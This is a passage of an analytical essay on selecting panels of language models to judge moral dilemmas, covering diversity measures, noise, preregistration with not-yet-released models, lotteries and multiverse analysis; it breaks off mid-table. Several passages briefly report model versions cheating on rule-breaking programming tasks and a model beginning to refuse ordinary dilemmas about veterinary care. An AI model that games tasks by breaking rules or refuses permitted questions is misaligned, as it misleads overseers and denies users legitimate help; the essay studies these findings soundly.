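The formula for effective votes uses errors, so it needs an answer key. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many distinct members a panel has. It needs only a measure of how similar each pair of members is, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical.

The calculation is simplest when every pair of models is either identical or wholly different. The designer sorts the models into groups of identical ones and writes p for each group's share of the panel. The score is e raised to the power −Σ p ln p, which grows as the groups become more numerous and more equal in size. If two of three models are identical and the third is wholly different, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so the exponent is 0.637 and the score is 1.89. The score would be 1 if all three were identical and 3 if all three were wholly different.

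Real models are partly similar and don't fall into neat groups, so the shares come from the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, which measure how much of the panel lies along each independent direction of difference. For example, two models with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used this score to choose panels. They compressed text to measure how differently models produce their answers, rather than how much the answers differ in meaning.

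1. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each.
2. For each pair of models, they compressed answers to the same prompt separately and together. Similar texts take up little more space together than one does alone. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 600 bytes together, their distance is (600 − 400) / 500, or 0.4.
3. They shuffled the bytes of every answer and measured the distances again. This let them remove the part of each distance that the answers' length and mix of characters would predict, leaving differences in order and structure.
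4. They gave each model a profile of its scores against all 38 models, and treated two models as similar if their profiles matched.
5. They calculated the Vendi score of all 501,942 possible panels of five and selected the 200 highest.
6. They compared these panels with others whose members were equally accurate, on ten sets of questions with known answers.

With a majority vote, the selected panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the comparison panels. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no answer won three votes. Since the members were equally accurate in both groups, the improvement probably came from fewer members making the same mistake. Results for pairs of models support this explanation. Agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 among the least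 similar fifth, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

This is the best evidence for seating models that differ. Its design also answers an obvious objection, because the selection used prompts unrelated to the test questions. The gain is modest, though, and Tieman and Markou think one reason is that today's models differ little from one another. No selection rule can add an outlook that no eligible model has. If every eligible model leans towards American values, as all 20 did in Haslett and colleagues' surveys, even the most varied panel will lean that way.

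Selecting panels by differences in the meaning of models' answers removed fewer wrong answers than selecting them by differences in the structure of their text. But a designer who wanted different moral outlooks would naturally compare meaning, and it is unknown whether models that structure their answers differently also differ in their moral views.

### When difference is only weakness

Tieman and Markou compared panels of equal accuracy. Many simpler measures of difference do not control for accuracy, and Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) shows how badly this can mislead. One such measure, which he calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that one or both models in a pair get wrong.

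The table gives invented results for two pairs of models on 100 questions. Each model in the strong pair answers 90 correctly, and each model in the weak pair answers 70.

| Outcome | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84 | 56 |
| Only the first model right | 6 | 14 |
| Only the second model right | 6 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 16 |
| Strict diversity | 16 | 44 |

The correlation between the two models' errors is 0.33 in both pairs, so each pair provides 1.5 effective votes. The weak pair scores almost three times as high on diversity only because its models make more mistakes.

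An exact identity explains the result:

strict diversity = 2(1 − mean accuracy) − shared failures

Adding the two models' error rates counts each shared failure twice, so the formula subtracts it once. For the strong pair, this gives 2 × 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.16, and for the weak pair 2 × 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.44. The error rates usually affect the result more than the shared failures do. In Donghwan Kim's three sets of questions, each tested on between 20 and 30 models, the correlation between strict diversity and the members' mean error rate was 0.991, 0.988 and 0.967. A designer who chose panels by this measure would mostly choose weak models.

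He also compared the majority vote of every possible trio of models with the trio's best member. The vote was more accurate in 9.95% of trios on general knowledge and reasoning, 4.68% on common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. These figures slightly understate how often the vote is more accurate, because he identified the best member from the same answers used to test the vote. When he used half the questions to identify the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the figures rose to about 16%, 13% and 3%.

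In every trio, at least one member correctly answered some question that the best member got wrong, but voting seldom turned that knowledge into a correct group answer. The two weaker members outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a mistaken one.

These results don't contradict Tieman and Markou's, because a varied panel can beat a less varied panel of equal accuracy and still lose to its own best member. They also don't show that a designer should always prefer the strongest models. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and tried replacing one or two. In all eight tests, some replacement raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and its variety by 25% to 56%. The removed models ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the added models ranked between 15th and 32nd.

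So a weaker model can improve a panel whose strong members duplicate one another. But Li and colleagues found these replacements by checking each panel's accuracy against human labels. They also tested the panels on the same items they had used to choose them, which probably exaggerates the gains. A designer who looked only for difference could easily have added a model that differed just because it was less accurate.

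### Disagreement without an answer key

When two models disagree on a factual question, a designer can check which is wrong, but the quarrel about Disneyland has no established answer to check against. If one model blames the girlfriend and another blames nobody, one of them may have misread the post. The difference may also be noise that would reverse if both models were run again. Or the models may give different weight to a partner's wishes and a person's savings. The designer wants this last kind of difference, but can't tell it from the other two by looking only at the verdicts.

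Agreement is just as hard to interpret. If every model condemns selling ventilators to the highest bidder, they may share a bias, or they may all have recognised that the sale is wrong. Kohli's method treats only shared errors as redundant. Without an answer key, a designer has to count all agreement against a panel, including agreement on correct verdicts. Public opinion could serve as the key, as it did for the toxic comments, but then a model that rightly disagreed with the majority would count as wrong.

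Noise is the easiest part of the problem to deal with, because a designer can measure it by running each model several times. The disagreement between two models should count only to the extent that it exceeds their disagreement with themselves:

excess disagreement = D(A, B) − ½[D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

D(A, B) is the probability that one run of model A and one run of model B give different verdicts, and D(A, A) is the probability that two runs of A give different verdicts.

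Suppose that on some dilemma model A blames the writer in 60% of runs and nobody in the other 40%. Two runs of A then differ 48% of the time, so an exact copy of A would also appear to disagree with it 48% of the time. Model B, which blames the writer in 90% of runs and nobody in the other 10%, disagrees with A only 42% of the time. By raw disagreement, the copy therefore seems more different from A than B does. Two runs of B differ 18% of the time, so the formula gives an excess of 9 percentage points for B and zero for the copy, which correctly ranks B as more different from A.

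On real dilemmas, noise is smaller than this but not negligible. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from the "Am I the Asshole" forum and ran each model three times. GPT-4.1 failed to give the same verdict all three times in 3.9% of dilemmas, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 6.2%, Qwen2.5 in 9.8% and DeepSeek V3 in 13.4%. Different models disagreed with one another in about 29% of dilemmas on average, so most of that disagreement is probably real. But a designer who ignored noise would give DeepSeek an advantage over GPT-4.1 for being less consistent.

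Verdicts also vary with how the designer asks the question. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions into a separate message at the start of the conversation changed 22.5%. Changing the format altered verdicts almost as often as changing the model did. Asking for the explanation first changed 13% of Claude's verdicts and 30% of Qwen's. Two models could therefore disagree much more in one format than in another, so the designer should measure disagreement in the format the panel will use.

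Developers have since replaced all four of those models, but newer ones are also sensitive to format. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on 18 dilemmas, varying the wording of the questions. The wording typically moved a model's rating by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, but the effects reached 0.9 when models had to answer yes or no. Some apparent moral disagreement may therefore come from forcing models to answer yes or no, and graded answers would be a better way to measure how much they disagree.

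### Choosing the dilemmas for the selection

The designer also needs dilemmas on which to measure disagreement. The disagreement that matters is on the dilemma the panel will judge, but to measure it, the designer would have to learn how every model votes on that dilemma before choosing the panel.

In the earlier example, a designer chooses a panel of five from a pool of 20 models. On a question with two possible answers, the most divided panel splits three to two. If the pool splits 11 to 9, there are 10,560 possible panels that split three to two, and the designer can pick any of them while following the rule.

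| Split in the pool | Panels that split three to two | Those that reverse the pool's majority | Share reversing, most divided panels | Share reversing, all panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 9 | 10,560 | 4,620 | 44% | 40% |
| 15 to 5 | 5,600 | 1,050 | 19% | 7% |
| 18 to 2 | 816 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The rule does not stop the designer from choosing the verdict. It also increases the chance that a panel picked at random from those it allows will reverse the pool's majority. When the pool splits 15 to 5, that chance rises from 7% to 19%, because the rule gives the minority two or three of the five seats when a proportional share would be about one.

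The designer should therefore measure disagreement on dilemmas other than the one the panel will judge, much as Tieman and Markou used prompts unrelated to their test questions. These dilemmas should resemble the one to be judged, since models that differ about family quarrels may agree about ventilators. There should also be many of them, because someone who compares thousands of panels on 20 dilemmas will probably find one that by chance looks very divided.

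Dilemmas that researchers have already filtered for disagreement are a poor choice for measuring how much models disagree. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of whether models can predict their own behaviour, kept only dilemmas on which three model judges disagreed strongly. That suited the study, which was meant to use controversial cases, but models will look further apart on such a set than on ordinary moral questions. If any of the three judges were also candidates for the panel, the set would exaggerate their differences in particular.

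### Outliers and deadlock

Even with perfect measurements, seating the models that disagree most favors those with unusual views. Suppose six models have positions of 0, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 on a scale where 0 means always respecting individual rights and 10 means always saving the most lives. The panel of three with the largest total distance between its members must include the models at 0 and 10, which leaves only one seat for the four moderate models.

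The Vendi score can have a similar effect. Tieman and Markou found that, in their data, it mainly measured how spread out a panel's members were, not how evenly they covered the directions in which models vary. A panel could therefore score high because its members were far out in a few directions.

An outlier's answers may reflect something that the other models missed, which would justify giving it a seat. But a faulty model is also an outlier. Falcon, which Awuni and colleagues excluded for declaring so many ties, would presumably have scored very high on a measure of disagreement. Subtracting noise would not remove it, since a model can be consistently faulty. The designer would also need a test of competence, which raises the same difficulties as ranking models by moral ability.

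A panel chosen for disagreement is also less likely to reach a verdict. Its members start further apart, which makes consensus harder, and some pairs of models already deadlock in more than a sixth of their debates. Voting avoids this only if a bare majority is enough. When Tieman and Markou required four of five members to agree, the panels selected for disagreement left more questions unanswered than the comparison panels did. When they did answer, they were right as often as the comparison panels, so the advantage they had shown under majority voting disappeared.

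A hospital that must allocate ventilators within 72 hours can't use a panel that fails to decide. A defender can reply that a deadlock shows the hospital that the question is contested. But a panel selected for disagreement will deadlock partly because of how it was selected. Asking every model in the pool would be a better way to learn how contested the question is.

### Panels meant to find arguments

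These objections apply mainly to panels whose verdict is supposed to count as evidence. On a panel meant to find arguments, deadlock does no harm, and an outlier is welcome because it may raise arguments the other models would miss, and readers can ignore any that are bad.

Donghwan Kim's results fit this reply well. In every trio, some member had information that the best member lacked, but the vote usually discarded it. A panel that reports all its members' arguments can keep that information, although someone still has to recognise which arguments are good.

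However, disagreement between verdicts is only a rough guide to this kind of variety. The majorities in Zohny's two debates both chose the lottery, but for different reasons. A designer who compared only verdicts would treat two models that gave those reasons as identical. Two models could also reach opposite verdicts by weighing the same two considerations differently, and the second model would add nothing new to the list.

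A designer could instead choose the panel whose members together raise the most distinct points. Suppose model A raises 10 relevant points about a dilemma. Model B raises 9, all of which A also raises, and model C raises 5, including 3 that A missed. A and C together raise 13 points, while A and B raise only 10. The designer would prefer C even though it raises fewer points than B, and even if all three models reach the same verdict.

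This method also helps with noise, because a consideration that a model raises in only one run out of ten may still be a good one. But a model that lists many trivial or irrelevant points would seem to contribute a lot, so someone has to decide which points count. That is probably easier than deciding which verdict is right, since people who disagree about the ventilators can often agree that a consideration is relevant.

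### Applying the four tests

A model's difference from the others is plainly a relevant reason to give it a seat when the panel's purpose is to find arguments. When the panel's verdict is supposed to count as evidence, difference is relevant if the models are about equally reliable and make different mistakes. A designer can check both conditions on factual questions, but neither is easy to establish on moral questions, so the evidence that varied panels make fewer mistakes applies to moral questions only by analogy.

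The rule "seat the models that disagree most" is too vague to pick out a panel until the designer chooses the measure of disagreement, the dilemmas, the question format and the number of seats, all of which the rule leaves open. Different measures gave figures of two and six votes for the same 32 models, which shows how much the measure alone can matter. Tieman and Markou's 200 selected panels also had very similar scores, between 2.07 and roughly 2.2, so a slightly different measure could easily have put another panel first.

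A designer can apply the rule before knowing the verdict if the selection uses different dilemmas from those the panel will judge. Responses to similar dilemmas may still let the designer guess how some models will vote, so it is important to choose the measure of disagreement and the dilemmas before seeing the models' responses.

The rule is less vulnerable than most to clones, models so alike that adding another brings a vote but no new view. Adding a third copy to a panel of two identical models and one wholly different one lowers the Vendi score from 1.89 to 1.75, so a company can't win extra seats by releasing near-copies of a model. Replacing a model on the panel with a minor update will also usually leave the verdict unchanged, because the two versions will usually agree.

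Some ways of measuring similarity weaken this advantage. Tieman and Markou compare models by their profiles against the whole pool, so a batch of new releases from one company could change the scores of panels that contain none of them. Measuring each pair separately would avoid this. An unusual new model is a larger source of instability, because it could take a seat at once and change the verdict on a closely divided question, even if the rest of the pool stayed the same.

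The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to models that had first met a minimum standard of competence. Donghwan Kim similarly recommends, for factual tasks, measuring the models' ability first and then looking for complementary strengths among models of similar ability. A moral panel could seat the most varied set of models that meet the standard. This would exclude some models that disagree only because they are faulty. But it would still give unusual moral views more seats than their share of the pool, and a designer would have to justify that if the panel's majority is supposed to count as evidence.

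## The view that the panel should be fixed before anyone can know its verdict

A designer who ranks models by capability or disagreement still has to make choices, such as which test or measure to use, and can make them to suit a conclusion if they know how the models vote. Another approach is to commit publicly to a panel before anyone can know its verdict, instead of looking for the one right panel. If the designer must also publish whatever verdict the panel returns, they can't keep trying panels until one gives the verdict they want. This argument comes from work on statistical research, and its extension to moral panels is a reconstruction.

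### Why ordinary preregistration fails

Psychologists and medical researchers preregister studies to stop themselves from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. This works because they commit to their methods before the data exist, when they can't know which analysis would give such a result.

Anyone can query a released language model, by contrast, at any time. A designer could query every model in the pool and then register a favourable panel. The registration would be dated and detailed, and the designer would follow it exactly, but they would have known the likely verdict before registering.

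*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a form of preregistration for released models. Researchers name the exact model versions, instructions and settings, say how they will treat refusals, and disclose which models they tried beforehand. Vaccaro concedes that someone could try many setups and register only what worked. The disclosure requirement is meant to address this, and Vaccaro argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

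Vaccaro also answers an objection by the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because researchers can search so many versions. When Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment, the results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other. This range shows why a safeguard is needed, but a designer who lies about earlier trials can still get past this one. Ordinary preregistration mainly helps honest designers, who might otherwise drop a model after the fact because its answer looked odd.

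### Committing to a model that is not out yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy for studies that use a model to label data:

1. The researcher develops the procedure on existing models.
2. The researcher preregisters the procedure, along with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model released after the registration.
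4. The researcher runs the procedure on that model and reports the result.

The researcher can experiment freely in the first step. The protection fails if a procedure tuned to give a false result on one model also gives it on the next.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Chatbots were not yet widely available, so the researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be zero. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No diet programme had started between the two days, and the second day was lower about half the time. A dishonest researcher might want the models to judge the second day lower more often, to suggest that a programme had started.

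The researchers ran both tasks on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using 11 configurations. Some configurations changed the wording, for instance by hinting that polished prose is a sign of AI. Others changed how random the model's output was or gave it ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. The researchers then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

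| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |
| Preregistered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) |

The last row is the researchers' trial of their own protocol, and the rows above also include its seven cases. They registered on 25 March 2026, when the latest model in their set was GPT-5.4. The next eligible model was xAI's Grok 4.20.

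These percentages probably overstate how much protection comes from differences between models. A model that guessed at random would judge the second day lower in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 food-diary hacks may have been luck. A lucky result often fails to repeat even on the same model. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would require 59 of 100 pairs. Only two food-diary results reached that level, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither reached it on the next model. The researchers found, however, that the protection held across a range of thresholds, except very low ones.

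About 24% of all their usable food-diary results counted as hacks, and a configuration that had just succeeded on one model succeeded on the next 27% of the time, so knowing what had worked was almost useless to the cheat. It helped somewhat with the peer reviews, where about 12% of usable results counted as hacks and a configuration that had just succeeded did so again 26% of the time.

A cheat could also choose the configuration more carefully. Thomas and colleagues tried registering either the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model or the one that had succeeded most often so far. At least 60% of these hacks still failed on the next model. When they considered each company's models separately, at least 50% failed, though there were few cases.

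The researchers also tested whether real effects survive the protocol, since one that made every result disappear would be useless. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model had detected the effect, the next model was about as likely to detect it as the first model was on a fresh sample.

The drawback is having to wait for the next eligible model. For a registration on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the mean wait was 14.5 days and the median 10.3. The longest gap between releases was 49 days, over the winter holidays.

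Waiting for a newer model without committing to a procedure would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, and a researcher free to search among them would have found one that worked.

### A sample commitment for a moral panel

Thomas and colleagues tested one model at a time on labelling tasks. They did not test panels, debates or moral questions, so the following is an untested extension of their protocol.

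Suppose a hospital system in England wants a panel's advice on which of the four rules in Zohny's ventilator case to adopt for a future shortage. The designer could lodge this commitment with a public registry:

- The panel will consider the attached description of the case and choose one of the four rules. The exact instructions are also attached.
- The eligible developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. No developer may be added later.
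- A model is eligible if it is a general-purpose conversational model that the public could not use, under any name, before the date of this commitment. Models sold as mini, lite, nano or small are excluded, as are models for special purposes such as coding.
- Each developer can have one seat. Its first eligible model takes the seat, until five seats are filled. If two models come out on the same day, the one listed first on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, has priority.
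- Before taking a seat, a model must correctly answer 18 of the 20 attached questions about the facts of the case and English law. If it fails, the developer's next eligible model may try.
- The panel will meet within seven days of the last seat being filled, using the models' default settings.
- All five models will answer at the same time, for three rounds. After each round, every model receives the others' answers, without names, in the order in which the models were released. Each model then votes privately.
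- The panel will hold five separate debates. A rule becomes the verdict if it wins at least three votes in at least three of the debates.
- A model that refuses to answer will be asked once more in the same words. A second refusal counts as an abstention, and nobody replaces the model.
- If no rule meets the threshold, the published result will be "no verdict". The designer may not run further debates.
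- If the seats are not filled within six months, the designer will publish that fact and end the project.
- The designer may not withdraw for any other reason and will publish every transcript and vote.

The ban on withdrawing matters because the seats fill one at a time, so a designer could privately ask the first four models for their verdicts while waiting for the fifth. This does no harm if the designer can't act on the answers, but a designer who could quietly abandon the panel could again select a panel by its likely verdict.

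Holding the debates within a short period guards against models changing after release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name was the same. Even naming a fixed version may not be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that one such version answered differently in August than in June, and had begun refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care. A designer without a rule for refusals would have to make one after learning which model had refused.

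The wait is manageable for a policy adopted in advance, but not for a hospital that must decide within 72 hours. The 20 models that Thomas and colleagues used were released about 15.4 days apart on average. If any eligible release could take a seat, filling all five seats would take roughly two and a half months, with 14.5 days for the first and about 62 more for the other four.

Filling the panel takes longer if each developer can have only one seat, and five seats then require at least five developers, one more than Thomas and colleagues studied. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) lists the release months of 44 versions from the six developers in the sample commitment, which allows a rough estimate of the wait. For commitments made at the start of each month from July 2025 to June 2026, five of the six developers would have released a new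 version after about two and three-quarter months on average, with a range of about one and a half to four and a half months. The list leaves out some releases, which makes the estimate too long, but any model that failed the factual questions would add to the delay.

### What a designer can still predict

A model may be available to some people before its official release. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, March 2026) reported that selected customers were testing an unreleased Anthropic model. Developers also offer models to the public anonymously. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, a model called Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter five days before the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (SiliconANGLE, August 2026) described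 another anonymous model, which anyone could use for free.

Thomas and colleagues' own trial may have had this problem. They date Grok 4.20 to 31 March, but a copy of OpenRouter's listing page *xAI* (2026) shows a beta version from 12 March, 13 days before they registered. The final version may have behaved differently, and nothing suggests that they used the beta to choose their configurations, but a dishonest researcher could have done so. The sample commitment therefore excludes models that the public could use earlier under any name. It can't exclude models that the designer tested privately, so designers who work for a developer or have early access should say so.

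A designer may also be able to guess how an unreleased model will vote from its predecessor. In Thomas and colleagues' data, 7 of 11 hacks carried over to the next release when it came from the same company, compared with only 11 of 56 when it came from a different one. The 11 same-company cases involve just two pairs of releases, so the difference may be exaggerated. But in the peer-review task, one configuration, which described AI detection as promising, succeeded on five OpenAI models in a row, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

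This matters more for a panel with one seat per developer than for a study that uses whichever model comes next. The designer of the sample panel knows that five of six named developers will supply the members. The only uncertainties are which developer will be left out and how much each developer's new model will differ from its last.

Suppose the panel chooses between two options, and the designer has picked five developers whose current models all vote for the lottery. The table gives the chance that a majority of the new panel also votes for it, assuming that each new model has the same independent chance of voting like its predecessor. The last two columns cover cases where the designer could find only four or three such developers.

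| Chance that each new model votes like its predecessor | Current models split 5 to 0 | Split 4 to 1 | Split 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 61% | 54% |
| 80% | 94% | 85% | 65% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

If models usually vote like their predecessors, the designer can still be almost certain of the verdict. The commitment offers good protection only if new releases often change their votes, or if the eligible developers' current models are closely divided.

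No study described here measures how often a new release reverses its predecessor's verdict on a dilemma, and related evidence is mixed. Ozer and colleagues gave their 44 versions programming tasks that could be passed only by breaking the rules. A version's family explained 31% of the variation in how often versions cheated. All six versions of Moonshot's Kimi cheated in at least 78% of attempts, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% and the next Anthropic version in the sample, Claude Opus 5, in only 2%. Predictions of a version's cheating rate were off by 18 percentage points on average when based on the previous version, and by 28 when based on the average of all the versions.

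A company's models resemble one another on moral questions, and Kirgis found that they also tend to change in a consistent direction. As they became more capable, most companies' models placed more weight on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. A designer could use that trend to predict how the next release will judge a case in which loyalty conflicts with fairness. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that later and larger Qwen models expressed values in a narrower range than earlier ones, which may make their successors easier to predict.

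On the other side, *The Moving Target* (2026) tested the trustworthiness of four families of open models and found that scores changed by six to nine percentage points from one generation to the next. Mitic and colleagues' results also changed noticeably when they kept only the newest model of each family. Such changes could easily alter the verdict on a closely divided question, but probably not on one where nearly all current models agree.

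A debate makes prediction harder because the designer would also have to guess each new model's inertia. But the designer could still run the debate with current models and use the result as a forecast.

### How eligibility rules can tilt the panel

The designer still writes the eligibility rules, and can write them with a verdict in mind. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, calls the equivalent practice in research "pre-hacking". A researcher who understands the field can often guess which design will give a favourable result, then register that design and follow it faithfully. In one of Maziarz's examples, early trials of the cancer drug trastuzumab enrolled only patients with a biological marker that suggested the drug would help them, and found large benefits. A later trial that left out the patients most likely to benefit found no significant benefit.

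Choosing patients by that marker made medical sense, which is why such choices are hard to police. Eligibility rules for models can seem just as sensible. A designer might exclude any model that refuses to answer a practice dilemma, since it would be of little use on a panel. But this would remove the more cautious models, like those that refused some of Haslett and colleagues' survey questions. If such models also tend to oppose withdrawing a ventilator, excluding them would favour the reallocation rule. A price limit or a list of approved developers could have a similar effect.

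Other people can at least examine the rules before the panel meets. A critic who sees that a commitment lists only developers whose current models favour the lottery can object in advance and ask for other developers to be added. It would be better still if supporters of each ventilator rule agreed on the commitment. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming several developers, and point out that if a researcher registers only one, others can see that.

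A designer could also lodge many commitments with different eligibility rules and publicise only the one that gave the desired verdict. If each of five commitments independently had a 50% chance of giving that verdict, at least one would do so 97% of the time. Registries have some defences against this. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, says that the registry AsPredicted never allows changes to a registration, flags registrations that are too similar, and links similar ones filed within days of each other. Thomas and colleagues add that some registries eventually make every registration public. But Maziarz cites a study in which the reports of about half of preregistered psychology experiments left out at least one planned hypothesis.

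### Preventing selection by result and giving a reason

A designer who commits to a panel before seeing its verdict can't select the models by their result. But the commitment doesn't supply a reason for choosing those models. Someone could commit in advance to the first five models whose names begin with a vowel, and this would not make the panel any better qualified to give a verdict.

The release date is also a weak reason for choosing a model. The commitment uses the next model because nobody has been able to run it yet, which has nothing to do with ventilators, although that model may be more capable than the last. Suppose two hospitals make identical commitments three months apart, and their panels reach opposite verdicts. Neither has cheated, but a patient refused a ventilator at one hospital who would have received it at the other could fairly ask why a date should decide who gets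 one. Maziarz raises a related problem for science, where many teams that each follow their own registered plan can produce a literature full of contradictory results.

Protection from selection also helps less here than in Thomas and colleagues' experiments. When one of their hacks failed, the false result disappeared, which was an improvement. A moral panel will usually return some verdict even when selection is prevented, and there is no known answer to compare it with. If the commitment stops a designer from arranging a majority for the lottery, the panel may choose reallocation instead, but that doesn't make reallocation right.

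This may not matter much to many readers, because their main worry was that the panel would be selected for its result. The sceptic argued that whoever picks the panel can pick the verdict. Committing to unreleased models can prevent this, even if many panels are defensible and the question gives no reason to prefer one. Vaccaro similarly argues that any single registered experimental design is arbitrary, but that registering it at least prevents researchers from quietly searching through the alternatives.

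Fixing the panel in advance is a good answer to an accusation of rigging, but a less satisfactory reason to treat the verdict as evidence, since an honestly chosen panel can still consist of poor judges. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to limit their claims to the models, versions and dates they tested. By that standard, the hospital could report that these five models favoured the lottery in a particular week, but not that AI systems in general do.

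A commitment is therefore most useful when paired with a rule that has its own justification. A designer who wants capable members can commit to a test and a minimum score, and one who wants variety can commit to a measure of disagreement and a set of practice dilemmas. The rule gives the reason for choosing those members, and the commitment shows that the designer did not adjust the rule after learning the votes.

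### Applying the four tests

The rule "seat the first five eligible models released after this date" fails the test of relevance unless the eligibility criteria provide a reason for choosing those models that suits the panel's purpose.

The sample commitment picks out a definite panel if its criteria are precise enough for an outsider to apply. Thomas and colleagues warn that writing such criteria is harder than it sounds, because developers keep introducing and retiring families of models. The designer would need to specify, for example, whether a model that Google releases under a new brand counts as general-purpose. A designer who could settle such questions later would regain some control over the panel's membership.

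The rule's main strength is that it fixes the panel before anyone knows the verdict, and it does this better than any other rule considered so far. The protection is still a matter of degree, because the designer may have had early access to a model or may be able to predict its vote from its predecessor's.

The rule does worst on stability. GPT-5.3 came out on 3 March 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March, so a researcher who registered on 2 March would have used GPT-5.3, and one who registered on 4 March would have used GPT-5.4. With one of Thomas and colleagues' configurations, GPT-5.3 judged the second day's food lower in 50% of pairs and GPT-5.4 in 55%, so registering two days later would have changed whether the diet programme seemed to work. Limiting each developer to one seat stops a company from gaining votes by releasing several similar models, but a minor update can still take the seat if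 it is released first. Committing to the rule determines which panel is used but doesn't show what the panels from other registration dates would have concluded. The designer would have to run those panels to find out, although Thomas and colleagues doubt that such checks prevent p-hacking when the researcher chooses which ones to report.

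## The view that panels should be drawn by lot or run in large numbers

Under every rule considered so far, someone chooses a panel or writes the criteria that determine it. A designer who can't show that one panel is better than another could instead draw the members by lot, or run many panels and report how often each verdict comes up. Nobody seems to have defended either approach for moral panels, so both are reconstructions from work in statistics and voting theory.

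### Drawing the members by lot

To hold a public lottery, the designer publishes a numbered list of the eligible models and names a future source of random numbers, such as next Saturday's national lottery draw. They also publish the formula that will use those numbers to choose models for the five seats, so that anyone can check the result. The designer must commit to a single draw, because otherwise they could keep drawing until they got a panel they liked.

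When a lottery picks the panel, a designer who knows how every model votes can't use that knowledge to choose the members. The lottery therefore works with models that are already public, unlike a commitment to use unreleased ones. A hospital that must decide within 72 hours could draw its panel the same day.

But the verdict still depends on which models are drawn. If the pool splits 11 to 9, as in the earlier example, a random panel of five returns the minority verdict 40% of the time. Two hospitals that each drew a panel this way would reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time.

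If the panel only votes, the designer doesn't need a lottery, because they can ask all 20 models and report the split, such as 11 to nine. A lottery is more useful when the members have to debate and 20 models are too many for one debate.

The reasons a lottery is fair among citizens may not apply to models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects human raters by lot so that together they approximate the US public, but a random draw of models represents only the list of eligible models. That list depends on what companies have released and what the designer has allowed.

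### Running many panels

Statisticians have a method for studying choices that nobody can settle. In multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report how the result varies. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps, which a designer could adapt to a moral panel:

1. List the choices that the question doesn't fix, such as the models, the speaking order, the wording and the voting rule.
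2. Keep the defensible options for each choice, and drop combinations that make no sense, such as a speaking order for models that answer simultaneously.
3. Run every remaining combination, or a random sample if there are too many.
4. Report the distribution of verdicts, including refusals and deadlocks.

Linde and colleagues applied the method to a study that found that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. They varied six choices, including which words counted as a mention of China, and ran all 144 combinations. Every combination gave a positive estimate, though in some the range of uncertainty included zero. Another study reported that hurricanes with feminine names caused more damage than those with masculine names, but a later multiverse analysis showed that this result depended on how the researchers had analysed the data.

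The designer can calculate the result of a simple vote for every panel, as described earlier, but has to run the debates to learn their results. A random sample of the 15,504 panels is enough to estimate how many would favour a given rule. Suppose 60% of all possible panels would favour the lottery rule for ventilators. The table shows the 95% margins of error for estimating that share from a sample, if each panel of five debates for three rounds and then votes. About one sample in 20 would miss by more than the margin.

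| Panels run | Answers needed from models | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
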